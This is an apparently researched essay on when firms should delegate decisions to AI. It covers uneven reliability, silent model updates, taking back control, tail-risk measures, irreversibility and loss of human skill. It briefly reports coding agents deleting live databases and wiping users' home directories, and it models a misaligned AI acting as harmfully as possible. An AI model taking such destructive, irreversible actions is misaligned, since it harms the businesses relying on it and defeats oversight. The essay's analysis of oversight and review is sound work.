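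The point of one half comes from assuming that benefits and harms are equally large. If a bank loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 90%. A group with that rate would then be the first to delegate instead of one of the last.

This rule has the advantage that the bank doesn't need to know the AI's error rate. The bank does have to know each group's repayment rate, check the AI's approval rates and know how much the AI's inputs could reveal. The last of these is the hardest, because a capable AI may infer a lot from data that look harmless. The model also assumes that the AI is either perfectly helpful or as harmful as possible, which is more extreme than most real AIs. A misaligned AI in the model is misaligned in every group at once, but the model just adds up the payoffs across groups. A bank that could survive heavy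 losses in one group but not in all of them would therefore need to be more cautious than the rule suggests.

### Uneven ability on similar tasks

A principal can know an AI's average error rate and still not know how likely the AI is to get the next case wrong. AI models may do one task well and fail at another that looks almost the same, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares such an AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The pylons are tasks for which the AI has the answers, and answers to the tasks between them have to be estimated from the nearest pylons.

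The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of at most 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's figure is within her limit. A test that weights topics equally can mislead in the same way if users' tasks fall mostly in the topics that the AI covers thinly. When Gans places the pylons at random, the average error that users experience is twice what you would calculate from the average gap.

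In Gans's model, a user who can't tell where the AI is reliable should delegate every task if the average error on the tasks she actually gets is below what she can tolerate, and otherwise delegate none. A user who can tell should decide task by task, and she can gain from an AI that the first user should refuse. For example, if the tolerable error is 90% of the average error and a perfect answer is worth 1, the first user would lose 0.11 per task by delegating everything, while the second would gain 0.31.

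Suppose a bank's AI errs on 0.2% of ordinary loan applications and 8.2% of unusual ones, and 90% of applications are ordinary. Its overall error rate is 1%, so if each error costs $100,000, delegating every decision costs an average of $1,000 per application. If the bank delegates only the ordinary applications and leaves the rest to people, who err on 3% of them, the average cost across all applications falls to $480.

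To do this, the bank needs a sign of the AI's reliability before each decision, such as a confidence score it has checked against past results. Learning from experience where the AI is reliable can be slow when tasks differ in many ways. A better model may still be unevenly reliable. Similarly, halving the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres makes it safer, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. Users of the same model face the same weaknesses, so one bank's record of where the AI fails would be useful to the others. Without such a record, banks may all make mistakes on the same type of loan.

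### When the cases or the model change

An AI's error rate can rise even if the AI doesn't change. If a recession raised the share of unusual applications from 10% to 40%, the AI in the last example would err on 3.4% of applications, more than the 3% that people get wrong. The bank should therefore monitor the mix of applications as well as the AI's errors. A recession would also affect every bank that uses the model at about the same time.

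Kaur points out that finding no errors on one set of inputs does not limit how often an AI may err on another, unless the tester has reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared two well-known safety tests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The tests are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, though they may still be a fair sample of real attacks, which they imitate.

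Suppliers also change their models, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and customers don't always hear about it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where other firms' software connects to a model, every hour for more than four months. For nine providers, it lists 37 changes in about 43 years of combined monitoring, or a little under one per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI and Hyperbolic to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Such changes can include retraining the model, compressing it or editing its standing instructions, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

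The method looks for shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to a single word or part of a word. Running it every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It detects that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. A bank could check that by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of old applications. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of these applications whose outcome changes, for example from approval to referral. That measure misses changes within an outcome, such as approving the same loan for a larger amount.

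Some of the differences will be noise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A bank that sees 4% of outcomes change therefore needs to know how many would have changed anyway. The same paper describes a larger shift. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a firm may not even be using the model that its compliance documents describe.

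Each change makes earlier evidence less useful. If the rounds in the 1,000-firm example are weekly and the supplier changes the AI once a year, the firms see 52 rounds of each version. Fifty-two rounds without a shared fault show only that it occurs in less than 5.6% of rounds, more than ten times the 0.5% they wanted to rule out. They can use evidence from earlier versions only if they have reason to think the update didn't add new faults.

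*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models old evidence as losing weight at a steady rate. The principal's estimate then settles between the AI's true success rate and her starting assumption. If the true rate is 80%, the starting assumption is 50% and new evidence arrives five times as fast as old evidence fades, the estimate settles at 75%.

Azevedo also warns that human corrections can hide an AI's decline. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 3% of the finished decisions are wrong. If its error rate doubles but the reviewers work harder and catch 85%, 3% are still wrong. A principal deciding how much freedom to give the AI should therefore record its errors before anyone corrects them.

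### Taking back control

A principal who expects the error rate to change can also switch who is in charge. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can switch a project between an AI working alone and a person working with the AI's help. Incidents tend to cluster because the AI builds on its own mistakes. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then misleads it again. In the model, each incident therefore raises the rate of further incidents, and this effect gradually fades.

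The supervisor should be more willing to take over after a cluster of incidents and to hand back control after a period without any. As a simplified example, suppose an AI normally causes one incident per 100 hours. Each incident adds 4 to that rate, and the addition halves every five hours. An incident costs $1,000, and a person who would prevent all incidents costs $50 an hour more than the AI. The person is worth the money while the rate is above 5 per 100 hours. Three incidents in quick succession raise the rate to 13, and it falls back to 5 after about eight hours without another incident.

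In the full model, the supervisor also chooses how thoroughly to check the AI's work, and every handover has a cost. Yan and colleagues trained a policy for these choices in a simulation. For projects that started with the AI in control, people were in charge 1% of the time when incidents weakly triggered further incidents, and 74% of the time when that effect was three times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the share of time people were in charge from 76% to 14%. Higher handover costs tended to keep projects in the mode they started in.

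The policy did better than leaving either the AI or a person permanently in charge, but only in a simulation where Yan and colleagues assumed that checking makes incidents less likely to trigger others. They also found that, in two sets of records from real agents, models that took account of earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. One test set contained only 52 incidents, and their labels were provisional. Neither set of records shows whether a person taking over would have prevented any incidents.

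To use the rule, the supervisor has to see how the project is going and learn of each incident soon after it happens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection would let incidents accumulate before she reacts. They also exclude emergencies that require an immediate override. The rule would be little help in version B of the 1,000-firm example, where no cluster of smaller incidents comes before the shared fault. The firms would take back control after losing $100 million, and might return it to the AI after a few quiet rounds even though the fault was still there.

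## Rare, very large losses

A supervisor can't take back control in time if the first sign of a shared fault is the loss itself. The firms in the 1,000-firm example therefore have to decide in advance how much weight to give a tail loss, which is a loss that is very large but very unlikely.

Losses can be very large because one error is extremely harmful or because many ordinary errors happen together. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) contrast thin-tailed harms, which add up from many small events, with fat-tailed harms, where the largest single event can outweigh all the rest. Heart attacks are thin-tailed because no single day could account for 99% of a year's total.

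A common model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution:

> chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m* / *x*)^*k*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and a lower *k* means a fatter tail. Suppose errors in version A of the example still happen independently and cost $100,000 on average, but their costs follow this curve with *k* = 1.5. Half of the errors would cost less than about $53,000. But about one round in 520 would include an error costing more than $10 million, and about one in 16,000 would include an error costing more than $100 million.

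In version B, the total reaches $100 million even though no single error costs more than $100,000. Limiting each decision to $1 million would prevent the largest losses in the Pareto case but do nothing in version B. Using several AIs with unrelated faults would help in version B but wouldn't make a single huge error any smaller.

### Measuring the tail

The expected shortfall here is the average loss in the worst 1% of rounds. It is the same measure as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

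In version A, the worst 1% of rounds consists of the 0.69% with 19 or more errors, plus enough rounds with exactly 18 errors to make up the other 0.31%. These rounds average 19.3 errors, so expected shortfall is about $1.9 million. In version B, half of the worst 1% are rounds with a shared fault, which cost $100 million each. The other half are ordinary rounds with at least 12 errors, which cost about $1.3 million on average. Expected shortfall is therefore about $51 million.

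| Cost per round for all 1,000 firms | People | AI, version A | AI, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Value-at-risk, 1% | $4.3 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $4.5 million | $1.9 million | $51 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 20% | $3.8 million | $1.5 million | $3.3 million |

Value-at-risk is the loss that the firms exceed in no more than 1% of rounds. It makes version B look safer than version A, because the shared fault occurs in only 0.5% of rounds. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that value-at-risk does not measure the severity of losses beyond this point, and that expected shortfall was introduced partly to fix this.

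A principal still has to choose what share of the worst cases to judge by. In version B, the AI is much worse than people over the worst 1% of rounds but slightly better over the worst 20%. Judging only by the worst 1% would ignore the other 99%, so she also has to decide how much average performance to give up for better results in the worst rounds.

These figures matter to someone who bears all the losses, such as a company that owns all 1,000 firms. For one independent firm, expected shortfall at 1% is $100,000 in all three columns, because that is the most the firm can lose.

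### Caring about more than the average

Standard decision theory already allows for caution, because it assumes that a principal should maximise her average utility (how much outcomes are worth to her) rather than her average wealth. If an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, she is risk-averse, and one large loss is worse for her than many small losses that add up to the same amount over different rounds.

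Suppose the company that owns all 1,000 firms has $110 million. The table shows the certain cost per round that it would consider as bad as each option, using two common utility functions:

| | Average cost | Utility is the logarithm of wealth | Utility is −1/wealth (more cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| AI, version B | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

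With logarithmic utility, the company delegates even though a shared fault would leave it with only $10 million. The more cautious company keeps people, but it would also delegate if it had more than about $124 million. Risk aversion is never a reason for an independent firm to keep people here, because delegating only makes its one possible loss less likely.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can be cautious in a further way. In her theory, described in Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice, apart from how much each outcome is worth to them:

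> risk-weighted value = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The outcomes are ordered from worst to best. *u*₁ is the utility of the worst, and *P*₂ is the chance of getting at least the second worst. The function *r* represents her attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing is worth 25 to her instead of 50. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) notes that two people with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore disagree about what a gamble is worth.

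Squaring the chances is equivalent to valuing a gamble by the worse of two plays, on average. If the company used this rule and valued every dollar equally, it would count the cost of using people as $3.3 million per round and the cost of using the AI in version B as $1.6 million, so it would still delegate. It would prefer people only if it judged each option by the worst of roughly six rounds.

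The main objection is that Buchak's theory violates the sure-thing principle. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) states this principle for losses: if two options have the same loss in some event, changing that shared loss should not reverse their ranking. The shared loss cancels out in expected utility but may not in Buchak's theory, so someone who follows the theory may refuse free information.

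The following choice is based on the Allais paradox, which Briggs (2015) discusses in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's book:

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A principal who squares the chances values the safe option at 1 and the risky one at 0.99. Suppose somebody offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the 89% event has happened, and to give her a bonus worth 0.005 if she accepts. If the event hasn't happened, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of yielding 2. She would value that at 1.65 and take it. Since she can foresee this, she treats accepting the offer as taking the risky option plus the bonus, which she values at 0.995, less than the safe option. She therefore refuses both the information and the bonus, although she could have accepted them and still chosen the safe option.

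Buchak replies that an agent who can commit herself to a plan will accept the bonus and keep the safe option. If the agent can't commit, Buchak says, the better plan was never available to her. Briggs objects that it was available, because the agent could have taken every step in it. Buchak's first reply works well for organisations, which can bind themselves with contracts and board rules. Without such a commitment, a principal who follows the theory could turn down free test results about an AI, which would be a serious drawback when error rates are uncertain.

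### Losses that end the game

Taking the same risk repeatedly can also justify caution. Taleb and colleagues argue that a person who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, however reasonable each risk looks alone. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets everything she has in every round. Each round, she has a 99.5% chance of gaining 2% and a 0.5% chance of losing everything, the same as the chance of a shared fault in version B.

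| Rounds | Average wealth | Gamblers with nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101.49 | 0.5% |
| 200 | $1,926 | 63% |
| 1,000 | about $265 million | 99.3% |

The average is high because a few survivors become very rich. A gambler who has lost everything can't use the survivors' winnings to start again. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) argues for this reason that people should judge a gamble by how it makes their wealth grow over time, not by its average over many gamblers. If this gambler bet only half her money each round, she would typically have about $360 after 200 rounds and could never lose everything.

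*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that when gains and losses multiply wealth, as they do here, judging choices by growth gives the same advice as logarithmic utility. Standard theory can therefore also explain why the principal shouldn't bet everything. The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang reject Peters's claim that his approach can replace economics, according to Erasmus School of Economics' *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*. Whoever is right, a principal who is ruined also loses everything she could have earned afterwards.

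If the company that owns all 1,000 firms had less than $100 million, one shared fault would bankrupt it. With weekly rounds, the chance of bankruptcy would be 23% within a year and 93% within ten years. Average costs per round don't reflect this risk.

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no benefit can justify any real chance of it. But they mean ruin on the scale of human extinction or the destruction of an ecosystem, and they leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A company's bankruptcy does large but finite harm. Repeatedly taking a risk also makes ruin certain only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the chance of ruin started at 0.5% and halved after every round, the total chance would never exceed 1%. Repairs could reduce an AI's risk in this way, though updates could raise it again.

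### When nobody knows how bad the worst case is

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any loss is infinite. He supposes that changes in a society's consumption follow a distribution whose spread people have to estimate from past observations. However long the record, there is still some chance that the true spread is much larger than they estimate.

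Allowing for uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes extreme ones far more likely. For a bell curve estimated from ten observations, a fall of six standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 15,000, compared with about 1 in a billion if the spread were known. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get larger, their probability falls more slowly than their harm rises, so their contribution to the expected harm grows without limit. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

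Assuming a worst possible loss makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends heavily on how bad that loss is. Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe and *V* the value people put on survival, as a multiple of their consumption. If *V* is 100, for example, they would want about 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. With the more cautious utility function used above, Weitzman's model gives:

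> share of consumption worth giving up to avoid the catastrophe = *qV* / (1 + *qV*)

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the share is 33% if *V* is 100 and 83% if *V* is 1,000. Weitzman considers 100 a rough estimate for an individual life, and thinks the value for civilisation is probably much higher. Nobody can measure the value for civilisation precisely, so cost-benefit analyses could justify very different policies.

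In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that Weitzman's result requires the harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued losses this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a hit. He also points out that fat tails aren't enough for the result. In a simplified version of the theorem with a Pareto tail, it holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is greater than 1 + *k*. That coefficient is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for a utility of −1/wealth.

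To estimate *k*, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Most estimates were around 4, and he calculates that even with *k* at 3, the coefficient would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But for falls of more than 70%, his estimate of *k* was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia, so the evidence is weakest for the disasters that matter most. Weitzman (2011), replying in a symposium that also included Nordhaus, later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

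Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears if people have strong reasons to believe total damage is limited. In version B, damage can't exceed $100 million, so the dismal theorem doesn't apply. A bank that delegates only small loans can also calculate the most it could lose on them, which is harder to do if the AI signs contracts or controls the bank's payment systems.

Rare losses can account for much of the average loss even when the size of each loss is limited, as the shared fault does in version B. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, similarly attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability below 5%. He adds that most risks people insure against are this unlikely.

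### The cost of refusing a safer system

People can cause disasters too, and refusing a better system does harm even when no disaster happens, so the risk that an AI could cause one isn't enough reason by itself to keep people in charge. Over 200 rounds of version B, keeping people would cost the firms about $400 million more than delegating, even counting one shared fault. In driving, keeping people would mean more injuries, if Waymo's crash figures are right.

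Weitzman asks whether applying his principle too literally would "freeze all progress", and notes that proposed remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, also have fat tails. If both options carry some chance of ruin, the principal has to compare those chances, because treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't favor either option.

People who take tail risks very seriously can still disagree about where precaution applies. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops could spread and cause irreversible harm worldwide. Weitzman considers these crops much less worrying than climate change, partly because countless genetic combinations have already gone through natural selection. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and how far it could spread, and the mathematics of ruin can't settle those questions.

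In Nordhaus's data on societies run by people, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. Many of the worst falls came from wars or changes in commodity prices, so they are weak evidence of how often loan officers all make the same mistake. But they are evidence against the 1,000-firm example's assumption that human errors are always independent.

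People might also all be wrong together, perhaps because they share a false belief about house prices. If this had a 0.1% chance of happening each round and their error rate stayed at 3%, their expected shortfall at 1% would rise from $4.5 million to about $14 million. If the chance were 0.5%, the same as the AI's, the AI would be better on both average cost and expected shortfall. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when delegation adds a risk of disaster that people don't already create, and when there is little evidence that the AI is safer in ordinary cases.

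### When tail risk should reverse the decision

A shared fault in version B would have to cause losses about five times as large, or occur about five times as often, for people to do better on average. A year of weekly rounds without a fault wouldn't rule out the higher frequency.

If the fault is smaller and rarer than this, delegating is better on average, and the risk of a very large loss could justify refusing only for somebody whom the total loss would seriously harm. A company with $110 million might reasonably refuse to delegate on behalf of all 1,000 firms, while each firm, if independent, could reasonably delegate for itself. If the firms are independent but somebody else would have to cover the losses from a shared fault, the firms decide whether to delegate while that other party bears the risk of a very large loss.

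The company can also limit the loss by delegating only part of the work. With the more cautious utility function, its best choice is to use the AI in about 600 firms and people in the other 400. A shared fault would then cost about $61 million. For the company, this arrangement is equivalent to a certain cost of $2.2 million per round, compared with $3.0 million for using people everywhere and $5.7 million for using the AI everywhere. But the loss stays limited only if the people in those 400 firms don't copy the AI's decisions.

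## Irreversible choices and the value of keeping people able to decide

Keeping people in 400 of the 1,000 firms limits the damage from a shared fault only while those people can still do the work. Delegation may become irreversible if the staff who used to decide leave or lose the skill, which takes months or years and can happen even if the AI never makes a serious mistake. An AI agent may also do something that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database that has no backup. A deletion takes a second, but a check beforehand can prevent it.

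### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing average costs and benefits favours irreversible projects too much if people will know more later. The comparison leaves out quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible step.

Suppose a bank gains 10 this year by automating a class of decisions. Next year it gains another 10 with probability 0.8, or loses 60 with probability 0.2 because the AI has a serious fault. The bank will know which outcome it faces by the start of next year.

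| Choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit irreversibly now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
| Wait for the facts | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Try it, with the option to stop | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

A bank that compared committing now with never automating would commit, since 6 is more than nothing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the corrected rule:

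> commit now only if net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The net present value of automating now is 6. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. Without learning, the bank would expect to lose 4 by automating next year, so it wouldn't automate, and waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8. The simple option value is what the bank would gain from being able to start next year even without new information, which is 0 here. Since 6 is less than 8, the bank should wait.

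The advantage of waiting over committing is only 2, though it's easy to mistake the 8 for it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) traces a published criticism of Arrow and Fisher to this confusion. It adds that quasi-option value corrects an analysis that has replaced an uncertain future with its average, and isn't a separate benefit to add to a good analysis. Irreversible choices can still be right. If automating gained more than 12 this year instead of 10, the bank should commit at once.

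The trial is worth far more than either alternative, but only because the bank can go back to its loan officers for free. If going back costs *c*, the trial is worth 18 − 0.2*c*. At a cost of 50, it is worth 8, the same as waiting, and at 60 it is worth 6, the same as committing. A bank can therefore start a trial and find a few years later that it has committed, because its loan officers can no longer do the job. In this example, the bank could spend up to 10 on keeping them ready and still do at least as well as by waiting.

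### When only use teaches

The wait is worth 8 because the bank learns the facts without using the AI. If it can learn about the AI only by using it, it learns nothing by waiting, and even an irreversible commitment is the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and accept that it strengthens the case for going ahead with some of the project. How much it strengthens the case depends on whether use is the only way to learn, and on how much use it takes. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone developing the land.

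A bank can similarly learn a lot about an AI's error rate by running it on old applications, or alongside loan officers who still make the decisions. But it can't learn from these tests how borrowers and attackers will respond once the AI is in charge, or whether its own staff will keep checking.

Suppose the bank can learn the facts only by using the AI, but any amount of use is enough. It can commit 1% of its decisions irreversibly and hold back the rest until it knows the facts. This is worth 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.98, almost the 8 it would get if it could learn the facts without using the AI. If it had to commit half its decisions to learn them, the trial would be worth 7, still more than the 6 from committing them all. Having to use the AI to learn the facts is therefore a good reason to run a trial just large enough to be informative, rather than to automate everything.

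Small trials are least informative about rare shared faults. Holding back is better than making a commitment only if a serious fault has at least an 83% chance of showing up in the first year. In version B of the 1,000-firm example, 50 rounds would reveal the shared fault only 22% of the time. Even then, a delegation that the bank can reverse is worth at least 10, because the bank can take the first year's gain and stop. Being able to stop therefore matters more to the bank when a trial is less informative.

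### Review before irreversible acts

An AI agent with enough access can destroy valuable data with a single mistaken command. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted businesses' live databases and wiped users' home directories this way. The incidents don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the commands that went well.

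Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would use up much of the time the agent saves and encourage approval by habit. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry needs less protection.

Xu and colleagues turn this into the rule that a person should step in when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. An agent's irreversible acts go wrong one time in 1,000, and each error costs $100,000, so reviewing one act prevents an average loss of $80. Its reversible acts go wrong one time in 100, but each error costs only $200 to fix, so reviewing one prevents an average loss of $1.60. If ten of the agent's 1,000 weekly acts are irreversible, reviewing only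 those costs $200 a week, compared with $20,000 for reviewing everything.

In the paper's risk score, irreversibility multiplies all the other factors, so an action that only reads data scores zero however uncertain the agent is. On 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, controls based on these scores cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, Xu and colleagues calculated the losses by rule and had to assume how much of each loss a control would prevent. The score ranked the more dangerous of two runs higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

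Reviewing only irreversible acts leaves some gaps, because many small reversible errors can add up to a loss the firm can't recover from, and software can misidentify which acts are irreversible. Insurance can pay for a lost database but can't restore it, so where possible it's better to make the act reversible, for example by keeping a backup that the agent has no permission to touch or by delaying every deletion for a day.

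### What happens to people's skills

A person who reviews ten acts a week may not stay good at it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find them. They compared procedures that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in all. According to Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or much larger.

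Nobody assigned the procedures at random, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that a change in effort, patient mix or other conditions could also explain the fall. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive without the AI's prompts. Patients would be equally badly off in either case, but attention may return in a day, while a lost skill takes retraining.

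The evidence from aviation goes back further. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. In simulators, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. This is discouraging for jobs such as approving loans, which depend almost entirely on thinking.

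AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. In the other, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it but, after losing access, scored below classmates who had never used it. Both experiments measured learning over a short period, so they provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have.

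Whether people keep their understanding seems to depend heavily on how they use the AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* reviews studies in which programmers and students who handed over whole tasks lost understanding, while those who worked with AI in some other ways kept it.

The review *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) suggests that prompting people to think early, while they set goals and divide up a task, may keep them engaged.

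Older tools also give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas a general-purpose AI can make that decision too.

### What a person adds to an AI

Even a skilled person may add little to a good AI in everyday work. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was better than the person. Singh and colleagues describe a randomised trial from that year in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In an earlier study of radiologists, AI predictions didn't help on average because the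 radiologists gave them too little weight and combined them badly with what they already knew.

Later results are better for some workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that AI raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14% on average and by 34% for the least experienced. The most skilled agents saw small declines in quality. These studies compare people with and without AI help but don't test what happens when the AI breaks down, so they can't show how useful a person is as a fallback.

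People also tend to approve what an AI proposes. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that users of an imperfect decision aid miss problems it doesn't flag and follow its bad advice. Experts made the same mistakes, and training hadn't prevented them. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

Approving without checking can be a rational choice for the worker. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model someone who can do a task himself, pass on the AI's answer, or check it first. In their main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. He gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Suppose doing a task himself costs him effort worth 2.5:

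> doing the task: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2
>
> passing on the AI's answer: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors passes everything on, and the success rate falls to 65%. By the paper's formulas, a worker who is good at it checks, redoes the failures he finds and raises the success rate to about 80%. For a given amount of checking, his payoff changes in proportion to the share he delegates, so he does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can therefore change his behaviour completely.

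A person who reviews an AI's decisions is most useful to a principal if their errors have different causes from the AI's. Suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases and a loan officer independently errs in 3%. If the officer decides every case before seeing the AI's answer, and the bank settles every disagreement correctly, only 0.03% of decisions stay wrong. If the officer instead accepts the AI's answer without checking in nine cases out of ten, about 0.9% stay wrong, which is almost as many as if the AI had decided alone.

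### How fast skill decays, and how much to keep

Three models from 2026 treat skill as a stock that shrinks without practice. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, describe a worker whose skill moves towards a level set by how much they use AI:

> change in skill per year = *κ* × [(1 − *u*) × full skill − current skill]

Here *u* is the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and *κ* is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who keeps *u* at one half ends up with half their full skill. In the simplest version of the model, in which using AI makes skill neither more nor less valuable, the best intensity is:

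> *u* = [*α* − *κ* × full skill / (*δ* + *κ*)] / 2*γ*

*α* is the AI's direct contribution to output, *γ* measures how quickly the returns to that contribution diminish, and *δ* is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future. The second term in the brackets is the future output the worker loses by practising less.

Suppose full skill is 1, *α* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.15, *κ* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1. The best intensity is then 0.5. Output jumps from 1 to 1.41 on adoption, stays above 1 for almost six years, and eventually settles at 0.91. The worker ends up less productive than before, but adopting the AI was still rational because the early gains raise the total discounted value of output by nearly 4%. Caosun and Aral call this outcome "steady-state loss".

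AI use becomes an "augmentation trap" when someone else chooses its intensity and the worker would have been better off over a lifetime with no AI at all. In another example, a manager who expects to stay for three years chooses an intensity of 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's policy and 0.86 under their own. The manager gets the early gains and leaves before most of the losses occur.

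Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model of a single worker to a firm with junior and senior staff, in which juniors become seniors only by practising on work that the AI can't do. As the AI covers more tasks, less of that work remains, and a firm that doesn't deliberately assign it to juniors stops producing seniors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they built their judgement without it.

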